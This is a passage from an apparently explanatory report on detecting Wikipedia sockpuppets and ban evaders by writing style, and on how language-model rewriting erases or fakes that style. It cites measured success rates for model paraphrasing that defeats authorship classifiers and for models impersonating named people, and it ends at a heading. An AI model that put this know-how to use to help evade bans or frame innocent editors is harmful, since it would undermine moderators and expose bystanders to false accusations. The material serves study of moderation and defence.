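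Some evaders in the data were already adapting. An evasion counted as successful if the child account stayed active for longer than its parent had, which was true of 2,718 pairs, or 32%. Successful children swore less than their parents, used more impersonal pronouns and had less similar usernames, but they overlapped with their parents' pages slightly more than unsuccessful children did (an index of 0.136 compared with 0.115). The classifier recognised successful children about as well as the others (0.91 and 0.90), which suggests that it relied heavily on something other than tone.

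Page overlap is harder to disguise than wording, because an evader who wants to win an argument about an article has to go to that article.

### Learning a new case from one account

Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, focused on writing and tried to make their test resemble a live investigation. They collected 23,610 investigations and used edit summaries, the short notes in which editors describe their changes. They defined sockpuppets as accounts that overlap in time, but took their cases from Wikipedia's category of confirmed sockpuppets, where volunteers also file ban evaders.

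At the start of an investigation, a clerk typically knows one account well and wants to know whether others match it. Earlier researchers often trained their programs on edits from several of an owner's accounts, so if the owner had adopted a new style for the second account, the training data already included it. Raszewski and De Kock trained only on the busiest account in each group and tested on the rest. For contrast, they used edits other people made to the same articles during the same period, so the subject of an edit revealed little about who wrote it.

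The study included only investigations with at least ten edits from the busiest account, five from the others, and at least as many edits by other people. This left 13,549 investigations, of which 12,194 were used to prepare the model and 1,355 to test it.

#### How meta-learning adapts

Ten edit summaries are far too few to train a neural network from scratch. One remedy is to train a single model on thousands of old investigations to tell sockpuppets from other editors, then adjust it to the new case. But the sockpuppets in those investigations belonged to thousands of different people, who don't share a writing style.

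Meta-learning uses the old investigations to find a good starting point instead. The aim is a model that may not recognise anyone yet but can learn a new person's habits from very little text. Raszewski and De Kock used a method called Reptile, which repeats a short cycle:

1. Copy the shared model.
2. Train the copy for five small steps on one old investigation.
3. Move every weight in the shared model (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) a fifth of the way towards its value in the copy.
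4. Throw the copy away and go on to the next investigation.

The third step follows the formula

new weight = old weight + 0.2 × (copy's weight − old weight)

If a weight in the shared model is 1.0 and training on one investigation moves it to 1.5 in the copy, the shared weight becomes 1.1. Over thousands of investigations, adjustments that help with most people add up, while those that help with only one person tend to cancel out. The researchers went through the old investigations five times.

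For each new case, the model starts from the shared weights and trains on the known account's edits for at most ten passes. It learns to give that account's edits similar embeddings and to place other people's edits further away. It then classifies the remaining edits one by one.

#### What it achieved

The model reached an AUC of 0.79 with meta-learning and 0.68 without it, while the model trained on the merged investigations reached 0.63. The gain from meta-learning was just as large in the smallest cases, those with 10 to 19 sockpuppet edits, where the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.79.

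Meta-learning raised precision from 60% to 69%, but recall only from 70% to 71%. The model mostly improved because it wrongly flagged fewer edits by other people. That is more useful than higher recall to a community that would rather miss a sockpuppet than block an innocent person, but about three in ten of the edits it flagged still belonged to someone else.

These scores are for single edits, whereas Niverthi and colleagues scored pairs of accounts, so comparing 0.79 with 0.90 does not show which method is better. Combining the verdicts on all of an account's edits might well give a higher score, for the same reason that pooling comments does. But about a third of the edits in the test came from sockpuppets, a far larger share than a clerk would find among ordinary accounts.

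About 24% of the edits had no summary to analyse, and nearly two thirds of those came from sockpuppets. The researchers calculated that a perfect judge of style who had to guess on the blank edits would reach an AUC of 0.97, so blanks alone do not account for the model's errors, though they do explain some of its worst results. In one investigation, the owner usually left the summary empty, and the model's AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance. In another, the summaries mostly just named the section of the article, as many honest editors' summaries do, and the AUC was 0.61.

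Raszewski and De Kock did not test their method on text that a language model had rewritten, although they expected future sockpuppet owners to hide their style this way. They also took no steps to prevent the method from exposing permitted second accounts. They conclude that the method cannot replace human-led investigations, and suggest using it as extra evidence in an open case or as a reason to start one.

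### Tools for CheckUsers

The most widely used stylometric tool on Wikipedia seems to be the work of one volunteer. Ladsgroup, a CheckUser on the Persian edition who also works for the Wikimedia Foundation, built it in his spare time from about 2019. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sockpuppet detection through text mining & machine learning* (2015), an entry in the developers' public task tracker, gives the tool's name as masz. The entry records a 2015 request for this kind of software. The request ranked 82nd of 107 proposals in a community survey, and Ladsgroup eventually closed it as more or less met by his tool.

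*Privacy on Wikipedia in the cyberpunk future* (Ladsgroup, 2022) describes a tool that compares how accounts use words in discussions. Ladsgroup writes that several Wikipedias already use it and that he gives it only to their CheckUsers. The tool draws plots for a person to interpret rather than just giving a score. The essay shows plots for two accounts with the same owner and for two with different owners, and the difference is easy to see. But he chose these two examples, and he gives no error rates.

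Ladsgroup's main worry was that the tool worked well enough to expose people who use a second account to write about sensitive subjects under oppressive governments, so in August 2020 he asked other Wikimedia developers whether he could keep the code secret. AntiCompositeNumber (2020) replied that he should publish the code but limit the tool's use. Only CheckUsers should have access, they should have to log a reason for each check, and the tool should compare two named accounts without searching for others. AntiCompositeNumber added that Ladsgroup should not make the tool if those limits did not reduce the harm enough.

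QEDK (2020) doubted that secrecy would achieve much, since anyone could build a similar model from public text, and thought the tool relatively easy to fool. John Erling Blad had given a reason earlier in the same discussion, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Blad wrote that word choice is not a fixed physical trait, and that programs that help people express themselves more fluently already change it. People who use the same program will move towards its wording and come to look more alike.

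The Wikimedia Foundation's researchers began their own project in 2017 and made slow progress. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Prototype new models to facilitate sockpuppet detection*, their early models improved from an AUC of about 0.5 to 0.72. A later model, which used only public edit logs, could tell whether two usernames had the same owner with a performance of about 65%. The first CheckUser who reviewed its predictions found that many concerned accounts that had not edited for 90 days, by which time the private data needed to follow up a suspicion was gone.

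The team's next model took one account and returned a list of similar ones for a CheckUser to examine, instead of giving a verdict. An experienced person can use such a list even if most of the entries are wrong. The model used only the pages that people edited and details such as when they edited. It ignored writing style because analysing the words in every edit would have been slow, and a model based on English habits would not have transferred to other languages.

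Wikimedia examined 996 known sockpuppet groups that had edited in 2020 to see how well page overlap links accounts. In 588 of them (59%), an investigator could start from any account and reach all the others by moving between accounts that had edited the same page. In most of the rest, the investigator would find only part of the group this way.

Linking accounts by page overlap also has a privacy advantage over linking them by writing style. Wikipedia advises people with legitimate second accounts not to use them on the articles and topics that their main accounts edit. Those who follow this advice have little page overlap for a tool to find, but a tool that compares writing style could still link their accounts.

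The Foundation's tool never became a regular feature for CheckUsers. Developers turned it into an extension called SimilarEditors, paused its deployment, and in 2023 removed it from the test site. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Undeploy SimilarEditors from Beta* (2023) explains that nobody was still developing it and that the coming change to temporary accounts might break it. The parent project, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Similar Editors tool*, is marked as declined. The Foundation has since built a feature that uses other signals on the site to suggest accounts to CheckUsers.

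### Only people who were caught

In all of these studies, the labelled sockpuppets and ban evaders are people whom someone, or some rule, managed to identify. Those who escaped detection are either missing from the data or labelled as ordinary users, and a larger sample would not fix this weakness.

Tests on known cases overstate recall because they leave out the evaders who were never caught. Suppose that 1,000 banned people return to a site and volunteers catch 300 of them. A researcher tests a program on those 300 and it finds 240, so its measured recall is 80%. The other 700 escaped notice because they moved to new subjects, wrote differently or behaved well. If the program would find only 70 of them, its real recall is 310 out of 1,000, or 31%, but the researcher could not tell this from the test. The gap is likely to be widest when the program uses the same clues as the volunteers,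 such as shared pages and familiar phrases.

Evaders mislabelled as innocent have the opposite effect, making measured precision too low. Raszewski and De Kock took their innocent edits from articles where sockpuppets had been active, during the same period, and an undetected account of the same owner might have been editing there too. If the model flagged an edit from such an account, the test would count a correct answer as a mistake. Some of the accounts that Niverthi and colleagues treated as having no successor may also have had one that nobody noticed.

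Researchers also exclude people who write too little. Solorio and colleagues discarded about 80 of roughly 700 cases because the editors had written nothing on talk pages. Mielinytė and Ross started with 20,361 blocked sockpuppets, of which only 2,483 (12%) had ever contributed to a talk page. Published accuracy figures for methods that compare comments therefore apply to a small minority of known sockpuppets.

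Some sets of cases may reflect what investigators happened to pursue. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, raised this concern in a review of research that used sockpuppet investigations as data on undisclosed paid editing. The reviewer asked whether the cases represented paid editing in general or just the work of a few PR agencies. If they came from a few agencies, a program trained on them might have learned only those agencies' habits.

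Before collections of real cases existed, researchers studied disguise by asking volunteers to hide their style or imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy. Solorio and colleagues argue that people who are really trying to avoid detection, and do not know that anyone will study their writing, make a better test. The people in their collection do have a real motive to hide, but they are the ones whose disguise failed.

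An unbiased estimate would require identifying account owners without relying on their writing or on anyone's suspicion. Kumar and colleagues came closest by using IP addresses, although this method would miss owners who used a separate connection for each account. Wikipedia could in principle run CheckUser on a random sample of new accounts, but its policy forbids this as fishing, and the privacy of thousands of innocent editors is a good reason to keep the rule.

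The data also predates ChatGPT. Niverthi and colleagues collected theirs in March 2021, and the Solorio and Kumar collections are older. Evaders and sockpuppet owners in these datasets who wanted to disguise their style generally had to do it themselves.

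## What does rewriting by a language model do to an author's style?

### Disguise by hand

People could hide their writing style long before language models, but it took effort. For *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each submitted at least 6,500 words of formal writing, such as school essays and reports for work. They then wrote a 500-word description of their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, and an account of their day in the style of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*. They got no guidance on how to do either, and the whole task took about an hour.

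The researchers trained three attribution programs on the ordinary writing and tested them on the two new pieces. Two of the programs did no better than random guessing on the disguised descriptions, and the third did only somewhat better. When the researchers added McCarthy to the list of candidates, the programs named him as the author of up to 67% of the imitations. Many participants said they had "dumbed down" their writing, and the texts contained shorter sentences and simpler words.

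*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the original design had overstated the effect of disguise. Brennan and colleagues had no control group. They compared the disguised descriptions with the participants' own essays, which often shared subjects with the training essays, so a new subject alone would have made the programs less accurate. In the repeat, everyone described their neighbourhood, but only a randomly chosen group was told to disguise their style or imitate McCarthy. With ten candidates, a program identified the undisguised writers about 40% of the time and the disguised ones about 20%. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so disguise removed about two thirds of the program's advantage over guessing.

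That is still a large loss for an hour's work by amateurs, but they produced only about 1,000 words in that time. Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006), in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, had already warned that adjusting a document to mislead attribution software can take a lot of work.

Disguises also seem harder to keep up in longer writing. Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt (2012), in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, studied "A Gay Girl in Damascus", a blog that Thomas MacMaster, an American man, wrote while posing as a Syrian woman. Ordinary stylometry worked better on his posts than on the short disguised essays.

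Brennan and colleagues also tested disguising a text automatically, using software to translate it into German or Japanese and back into English. One attribution program was still at least 75% accurate, compared with 85% on the originals, and the translations often lost the meaning. One of McCarthy's sentences came back beginning "You are dead, that there always is set". When the experiment was repeated with newer software, the translations rarely changed the meaning drastically, and they confused the attribution program nearly as much as imitating McCarthy did. But the software sometimes kept a writer's misspellings, such as "optomistic".

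### Why a model's rewriting removes style

Stylometry works because there are many ways to say the same thing, and each writer tends to keep choosing the same ones. A language model that rewrites a comment produces new text one piece at a time, picking from the words that its training has made probable at that point. The comment's meaning limits those choices much more than the author's habits do. Whether the new text uses a semicolon, starts a sentence with "but" or has "don't" rather than "do not" therefore depends mostly on the model, which replaces even habits that the author never noticed.

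The invented reservoir dispute can show the effect in numbers. Suppose that the owner of Pelham9 runs every comment through a model, and that the result is one fifth the owner's habits and four fifths the model's. (Real rewriting is not such a tidy mixture.) On the same four standardised features as before, suppose that the model's habits are (1, 0.5, −1, −1.5), meaning that it uses "the" rather often and semicolons and contractions rarely. Pelham9's vector becomes

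0.2 × (−0.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.75) + 0.8 × (1, 0.5, −1, −1.5) = (0.7, 0.7, −0.5, −1.35)

Its similarity to Harrow Lane, the blocked account with the same owner, falls from 0.93 to 0.40, so a clerk would probably miss the link.

Now suppose that Corvedale, the innocent editor, uses the same model to tidy up comments. Corvedale's vector becomes (0.8, 0.2, −0.9, −0.9), and its similarity to Pelham9's rises from −0.78 to 0.89. The two accounts now look like they belong to one person because both mostly reflect the model's habits. Rewriting can therefore cause false accusations as well as missed evaders.

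Something similar happened when people disguised their writing by hand. Brennan and colleagues noticed that their programs kept attributing disguised passages to the same few participants, whose normal style happened to resemble other people's disguised writing. The researchers wondered whether a machine could create a generic writing style.

### How much one rewriting removes

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured how much harder it becomes to identify people by their writing when they aren't trying to hide who they are and only ask an AI assistant to improve a message. Their measure is the idiolect erasure rate, an idiolect being one person's particular way of using language. It is an attribution program's accuracy on the original messages minus its accuracy on the rewritten ones, in percentage points.

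The study used three collections of writing from before modern generative AI: personal blogs by 50 people, emails by 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and Reuters news articles by 25 journalists. The messages averaged 190 words. The researchers set aside some of each author's messages and gave the rest, in their original form, to two attribution programs. One counted short sequences of characters and words. The other, LUAR, the neural model that produces style embeddings, compared each message with the average embedding of each author's other texts.

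Malik and Awan chose LUAR because it responds to more than subject matter. When they shuffled the words in each message, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the sentence structure, LUAR's accuracy fell from 71% to 20.5%. The accuracy of a general-purpose embedding model that mostly represents meaning fell only from 38.5% to 36%.

They then had a language model rewrite the messages that they had set aside. In the light condition, the model corrected only grammar and spelling. In the heavy condition, it rewrote each message to be clearer and more professional. In a third condition, it improved the message while trying to preserve the author's voice. Heavy rewriting had these effects:

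| Collection | Accuracy of guessing | Sequence counts, original | Sequence counts, rewritten | LUAR, original | LUAR, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 2% | 81.0% | 42.5% | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Emails | 5% | 93.8% | 65.1% | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News | 4% | 91.0% | 81.0% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

LUAR lost 66.5 points on blogs and 52.5 on emails. It still performs well above chance, since finding the right blogger among 50 in 15% of cases is more than seven times the 2% expected from guessing.

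The counting program's score fell less, probably because names and subject words remain after a rewrite. The email result is also partly due to Enron employees signing their messages. After Malik and Awan removed the signatures and quoted text, the counting program scored 85% instead of 94% before rewriting, and rewriting still lowered its score by about 30 points.

News was the exception for LUAR, which lost only one point there. Each journalist covered a fixed subject, and rewriting an article about a company's earnings doesn't change its subject. When Malik and Awan counted only function words, accuracy fell substantially on news too, so rewriting had changed the journalists' style, and LUAR had been relying on their subjects. A ban evader who returns to the same quarrel is in some ways more like these journalists than like the bloggers, but the other people in the quarrel write about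 the same subject, so it does less to identify the evader.

Light correction did much less damage than heavy rewriting. The counting program lost 5 points on blogs and 3.7 points on emails, though the drop on emails could have been chance. LUAR lost 15 points on blogs after correction by a conventional grammar program, less than a quarter of the loss from heavy rewriting. But a spelling and grammar check also removes recurring slips, such as a missing space after a full stop. That loss matters to people who compare accounts by eye, and these averages don't show it.

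Asking the model to keep the author's voice helped the counting program but did not reverse most of LUAR's loss. People who use an assistant this way may believe the result still sounds like them, and their friends may agree, but Malik and Awan measured only recognition by software.

A small model was enough to produce these effects. Most of the tests used a version of Qwen2.5, a freely downloadable model, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The commercial models GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash lowered LUAR's score by 52 to 61 points on blogs and emails, about as much as the small model did. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may preserve an author's voice more faithfully when asked to, but the experiment did not test them.

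### What a 92% success rate covers

*Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) reports a maximum success rate of 92% for rewriting meant to defeat authorship verification. The researchers attacked only one verifier, a neural network called BigBird, using pairs of texts of about 260 words each. The texts came from fan fiction and from celebrities' tweets, which the researchers joined together to reach that length.

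The researchers measured the success rate only on pairs of texts that shared an author and that the verifier had recognised correctly. They rewrote one text in each pair and counted how often the verifier changed its answer. On fan fiction, six ways of rewriting succeeded 6%, 23%, 50%, 57%, 80% and 83% of the time. On tweets, they tried only four, which succeeded 54%, 90%, 92% and 92% of the time. The "maximum" of 92% therefore comes from two of the ten results, both on tweets and against the same verifier.

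The kind of text mattered as much as the method. One general-purpose model, given a plain request to paraphrase, succeeded 23% of the time on fan fiction and 90% on tweets. The researchers suggest that this is because people write stories and social media posts differently. That would make moderators' work harder, since their members' comments are closer to tweets, but two collections of text are too few to establish a rule.

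Some of the successful rewrites also changed what the text said. In one example, a burst of light engulfs Voldemort and his followers and makes them vanish. The method that scored best on fan fiction rewrote this as Harry Potter facing his enemy and causing his "demise", leaving out the light and the followers. On tweets, the three methods that succeeded at least 90% of the time scored between 63 and 65 on an automatic measure of how well they preserved meaning, while the one that succeeded 54% of the time scored 75. A person trying to win an argument needs to keep most of the details, so the methods that preserve more meaning are probably a better guide to what evaders could use.

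In a separate test on fan fiction, the verifier's performance began to decline only after the researchers had rewritten 50% to 60% of a text.

Alperin and colleagues also tested impersonation, which an evader could use to frame someone else. They had language models rewrite other people's stories in the style of five fan-fiction authors, then checked whether the verifier attributed the results to those authors. The success rate ranged from 11% to nearly 80%, depending on the author and the method, and averaged 50% for one model and 55% for a larger one. Zeng and Nini tested impersonation against other verification methods and concluded that prompting a language model does not evade them. Success therefore seems to depend a good deal on the verification method.

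### What pooling an account's posts recovers

Moderators rarely have to judge an account by one comment. Pooling an account's posts makes attribution much more accurate when the text hasn't been rewritten, so it might also reveal the traces of an author's style that survive rewriting.

Malik and Awan tested the effect of pooling messages on 20 of their bloggers. With eight original messages from each, LUAR identified every author. With rewritten messages, its accuracy levelled off near 50%, and they concluded that pooling does not recover an erased identity. But that accuracy suggests that rewriting only partly erased the authors' identities. Random guessing among 20 people is right 5% of the time, so LUAR did about ten times as well as chance. Its choice raises the odds that the person it names is the author from 1 to 19 to about even, which is far from proof but still considerable evidence.

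Chance variation shrinks as posts accumulate, so it doesn't explain the levelling off. The reservoir example suggests another explanation. Malik and Awan compared rewritten messages with a profile built from original ones, so only the rewritten messages contained the model's habits. Because those habits are the same in every message, pooling messages doesn't average them out. LUAR would then remain biased towards whichever authors write most like the model.

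Ma and colleagues tested whether LUAR could match authors when both sets of posts being compared had been rewritten. They took 250 Reddit users who had posted about poverty and financial hardship and split each person's posts into two groups. LUAR received one person's first group and ranked everyone's second groups by similarity to it. The table shows how often the right person was in the top eight, which would happen 3.2% of the time by chance.

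| Posts in each group | Original posts | KiP | JAMDEC | AAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 17.6% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 63.6% | 27.2% | 11.8% |
| 6 | 99.2% | 72.0% | 38.0% | 19.3% |
| 12 | 100% | 91.2% | 60.0% | 49.8% |
| 16 | 100% | 97.8% | 74.8% | 60.7% |

*Keep It Private* presents KiP, a language model that Bao and Carpuat trained further by trial and error, rewarding rewrites that hid the author while staying fluent and true to the original. JAMDEC, another system from 2024, extracts a text's keywords, has small language models write many new versions around them, and filters out the bad ones. Both systems rewrite each post separately.

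Ma and colleagues' own system, AAST, is designed to protect a whole account. It summarises each post, generates several new versions from the summary, and then chooses among the versions of all the posts together. It favours a combination that makes the two halves of a person's history look less like each other and more like other users' histories. Without this joint choice, accounts were easier to link, and the quality of the text was about the same. The table shows one of two variants, and the other did about equally well.

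No rewriting system prevented accounts from being linked once there were enough posts. With 16 posts rewritten by KiP, the weakest system, LUAR did about as well as with four original posts. With AAST, the strongest, it needed 12 posts to match a single original one. Rewriting thus multiplied the amount of text an investigator needs by about four to twelve. The median child account in Niverthi and colleagues' data made only six edits. With six posts, LUAR found 99% of authors from their original text but only 19% after AAST had rewritten it.

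Both experiments fit the idea that pooling works when both sides are rewritten in the same way, because the model's habits then cancel out. If so, an investigator who suspects that a new account's comments are rewritten could run the banned account's old comments through a similar model before comparing them. This is only an inference from two experiments that also differ in other ways. Ma and colleagues used more candidates and different rewriting systems, and counted a place in the top eight as success, while Malik and Awan required first place.

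Some of the signal LUAR recovered may also come from subject matter rather than style. AAST preserves the meaning of each post, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that topics, events and preferences can remain after rewriting. Someone who repeatedly posts about the same illness and rent arrears is recognisable even if their writing style changes.

LUAR was also not a neutral test of AAST, which uses a version of LUAR to choose among candidate texts. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a program that counts character sequences to test whether two groups of 16 posts had the same author. Its AUC on the Reddit posts was 0.72 with the better variant of AAST, 0.84 with KiP and 0.90 with JAMDEC, so AAST also did better than the other two methods on a test it had not optimised against.

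That protection may harm other users. AAST moves an account's style towards those of similar users, and Ma and colleagues warn that software may then attribute the account to one of them. In a large community these mistakes would be spread across many people, but on a small forum they might keep affecting the same few.

### Rewriting the rewritten text

If one rewrite by a model removes most of a person's style, a second might remove the rest, or a model might be able to restore it. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (Nguyen, Hu and Le, 2025) tested both possibilities on American presidents' speeches, posts from the question-and-answer site Quora, and essays by ordinary people. Four commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3) disguised texts, imitated authors and judged authorship.

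The best judge, o3-mini, was right 89% of the time on unaltered texts. When it had only disguised texts to compare with an author's real writing, its accuracy was between 51% and 76%, depending on the collection and the model that disguised them.

The researchers then ran five cycles in which one model imitated the author and another disguised the result. The judge's accuracy rose after each imitation and fell after each disguise. Imitation recovered part of the original style, but less each time. On Quora posts and essays, imitation became much less successful after the first cycle.

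The texts also lost content. The speeches began with recognisable subjects, such as elections, war and jobs, and drifted towards generic, repetitive material. If an evader kept rewriting a comment with a model, the comment would eventually stop making its point.

A model's imitation of someone's style is not good evidence that they wrote the original text. In some runs the researchers gave the models information about each author, such as a name or field of study. Without this information, the judge's accuracy fell, most of all for the presidents. The models had therefore taken part of the restored style from what they knew about famous people, not from the disguised text. If a moderator asked a model to restore Pelham9's comments to their original style and gave it Harrow Lane's comments as a guide, the result would probably resemble Harrow Lane's writing, whoever had written Pelham9's comments.

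### Ordinary editing

Most people who put their writing through a model have nothing to hide, and their use of it also changes what moderators see. In the 2020 discussion among Wikimedia developers, John Erling Blad predicted that writing aids would make their users look more alike. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, looked for such an effect in the English of academic authors. ("L1" means a person's first language.)

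One study trained two classifiers to guess an author's native language from the abstract of a scientific paper, then tested them on 1,200 abstracts about language technology from three periods. With eight possible answers, counting British and American English separately, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. One classifier's accuracy fell from 72.8% on abstracts from 2015 or earlier to 65.0% on those from 2016 to 2022 and 63.3% on those from 2023 to 2025. The other followed the same pattern.

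Only the first of these drops was large enough to rule out chance. It coincided with the arrival of good machine translation rather than with ChatGPT, though other changes in the field over those years could also explain it. Japanese authors became much harder to recognise, but Chinese authors did not.

Utami and Sasano also had models rewrite the abstracts, and this weakened the traces more than a decade of change had. On the oldest abstracts, the first classifier's F1 score fell from 0.73 to 0.46 after rewriting by GPT-4o and to 0.37 after rewriting by Google's Gemma 3. The classifier mistook many rewritten abstracts by other authors for American ones. It recognised 56% of the British abstracts before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11% afterwards. The researchers regard these figures as an upper limit on the effect in practice, since authors use models selectively and seldom rewrite a whole abstract.

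Millions of people can share a native language, so these results do not directly measure how well software can recognise an individual. They do suggest that the ordinary style against which moderators compare accounts is changing. As more members have a model polish their comments, the polished style becomes common, and a resemblance between two polished accounts is weak evidence that one person owns both. An honest member whose English suddenly improves may also look like a different person, or like somebody with something to hide. Whether software can reliably detect machine polishing is a separate problem.

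### From laboratory texts to banned accounts

None of the experiments above used writing by people who had returned after a ban. The texts came from bloggers, Enron employees, journalists, fan-fiction writers, celebrities, presidents, academics and Reddit users describing money troubles. Some differences between these writers and ban evaders cause the experiments to understate how effective rewriting would be in practice, and others cause them to overstate it.

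Malik and Awan's programs chose among only 20 to 50 people, and the right author was always on the list. LUAR's 50% accuracy among 20 bloggers would be much lower among a large site's thousands of banned accounts. The messages also averaged 190 words, so they contain more evidence than the short replies and edit summaries that make up many accounts' histories.

However, the researchers rewrote every message they tested, and a real person may be less consistent. Somebody who uses a model for long arguments may type a quick, angry reply unaided. In Ma and colleagues' test, four original posts were enough for LUAR to place 98% of authors in its top eight. A few lapses could therefore expose someone after months of disguise, if the moderator can tell which posts weren't rewritten. The signal is weaker when they are mixed with rewritten posts.

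Evaders can also learn from being caught. Someone whose second account is banned after a week can try a different approach with the third, whereas the rewriting systems in these studies got no feedback from moderators.

Researchers could run a more realistic test with existing data. Niverthi and colleagues' pairs of parent and child accounts date from before ChatGPT. A researcher could have a model rewrite each child account's comments, leave everything else unchanged, and run the same classifier again. The drop in accuracy would show how much the detection of real ban evasion depended on wording.

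## Does the rewritten text give itself away?

A language model that rewrites a comment replaces many of the author's habits with its own, which moderators might learn to recognise. Suppose that the owner of Harrow Lane and Pelham9, in the invented dispute over the reservoir, now puts every comment through a model. The owner might ask it to imitate Corvedale, an innocent editor, to throw suspicion on them. A clerk would then want to know whether the comments could pass as Corvedale's writing, and perhaps whether a machine wrote them. Software is fairly good at rejecting imitations, but much worse at recognising machine-written text in the sort of edits that people make. Neither answer would show whether Harrow Lane and Pelham9 have the same owner.

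### Imitating a particular person

Zeng and Nini tested a kind of impersonation that a forensic linguist might meet, in which a forger has samples of someone's messages and access to a commercial model. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew their targets from emails by 76 Enron employees, text messages and online chats by 46 people, and tweets by 60 people. In each collection, they picked one text by one author and had the model rewrite it in the style of each of the others, using samples of that person's writing. Every imitation in a collection started from the same text, so the content of that text could not explain why one imitation scored better than another.

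They tried four ways of instructing the model, from a single sentence to a procedure in which it drafted several versions and chose among them. They then used six verification methods to compare the results with the target's real writing. Three of the methods rely on features that a person can inspect, such as shared sequences of nine characters or the order of grammatical words. For these, the researchers replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their parts of speech to limit the influence of subject matter. The other three are neural networks, including LUAR. The researchers calibrated every score and reported the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours the target as the author and negative if it favours somebody else.

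Most results were negative in all three collections. The evidence against the imitations was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. One neural network, AdHominem, gave scores close to zero, which are inconclusive. The elaborate instructions worked no better than the single-sentence one.

Some of the methods rejected imitations more reliably than they rejected real messages by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for imitations than for real emails by other people. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR correctly rejected at most 59% of those real emails and mistook the rest for the target's own. It may therefore be harder for LUAR to tell apart two colleagues who write alike than to detect a language model's imitation.

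### Too varied to be one person

Zeng and Nini traced part of the failure to the variety of the model's wording. One of their measures was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The sentence "the dam is old and the dam is leaking" has nine words, six of them different, so its ratio is 6/9, or 0.67. A model might turn it into "the dam is old and the structure now leaks", which has eight different words out of nine and a ratio of 0.89. Longer texts repeat more words, so the researchers cut all the texts to the same length before comparing them. They also measured how unpredictable the words were, and how far a compression program could shrink each text, since repetitive text shrinks more.

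On all three measures, the imitations were more varied than the target's real writing. People reuse the same words and phrases, which is much of what makes their writing recognisable. The method that looks for shared nine-character sequences found too few in the imitations, which probably explains why, on Enron emails, it correctly rejected imitations at a 40% higher rate than real emails by other people.

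LUAR's success is harder to explain, because its 512 numbers don't show which features of a text it relied on. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR and STAR, another of the neural networks, may have been partly detecting machine-written text. If so, they rejected forgeries at least partly for sounding machine-written rather than for differing from the target's style.

The researchers used GPT-4o's default randomness settings, and different settings might have produced less varied text. They also studied a forger who makes one attempt and gets no feedback. A more persistent forger could run a verification program and revise the text until it passed.

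Even a reliable rejection gives the clerk limited help. If software shows that Corvedale probably did not write Pelham9's comments, Corvedale has a defence, but anyone else on the site could still have written them.

### Copying instead of imitating

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models newer than GPT-4o, all available in January 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek 3.2, and the standard and Pro versions of OpenAI's GPT 5.2. For each test, a model received three product reviews by one Amazon customer, about 2,100 words in all, and had to write a review of a different kind of product in the same style. The study used 100 customers, with two sets of samples for each and two versions of the instructions, so each model wrote 400 reviews.

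The researchers compared six style-embedding models on real reviews and chose LUAR to judge the imitations. LUAR separated pairs of reviews by the same customer from pairs by different customers with an AUC of 0.96. The researchers measured the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Two reviews by the same customer were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different customers were 0.37 apart. A distance of 0.265 best separated the two groups, so they counted an imitation as successful if it was closer than that to the customer's real reviews.

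Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. The other three models never succeeded. Gemini's reviews were 0.30 away from their targets on average. Every other model's reviews were further from the target than a random stranger's review would be.

Gemini's lead came mostly from copying. It wrote 200 reviews for each version of the instructions, and in each set Gupta and Ishihara found about 700 sentences that matched a sample exactly, or three to four per review. Gemini also wrote a customer's sentence "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" with "the developers" in place of "fitbit". One version of the instructions forbade copying, but that made almost no difference.

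Some repetition is normal. When the researchers compared one half of each customer's real reviews with the other half, they found 58 exact matches across the 100 customers. Most of the other models repeated the customers' phrases less than the customers did, which fits Zeng and Nini's findings on variety. A clerk could catch forgeries like Gemini's with a plain text search, because a comment that reuses several whole sentences from somebody's history is suspicious whatever its style-embedding score.

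The 32.5% figure is probably too high for most people. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 customers, out of 2,144, whose own reviews were most alike, and five of the six models came significantly closer to a customer's style when it was more consistent. An unusual style made no reliable difference. The threshold was also generous for these customers, whose reviews were only 0.13 apart on average, and a judge who knew how consistently they wrote would have set a stricter one.

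Neither study asked people to judge the imitations, although people do most of the judging on Wikipedia and Reddit. A clerk who remembers Corvedale's favourite phrases may believe Corvedale wrote a comment that repeats them, even if software rejects the match. Jamie Starbuck's emails in his wife's name fooled some of the people who received them, but not the linguist who analysed them. Gupta and Ishihara warn that deceiving a reader may be much easier than passing a verification system.

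### The 78% figure

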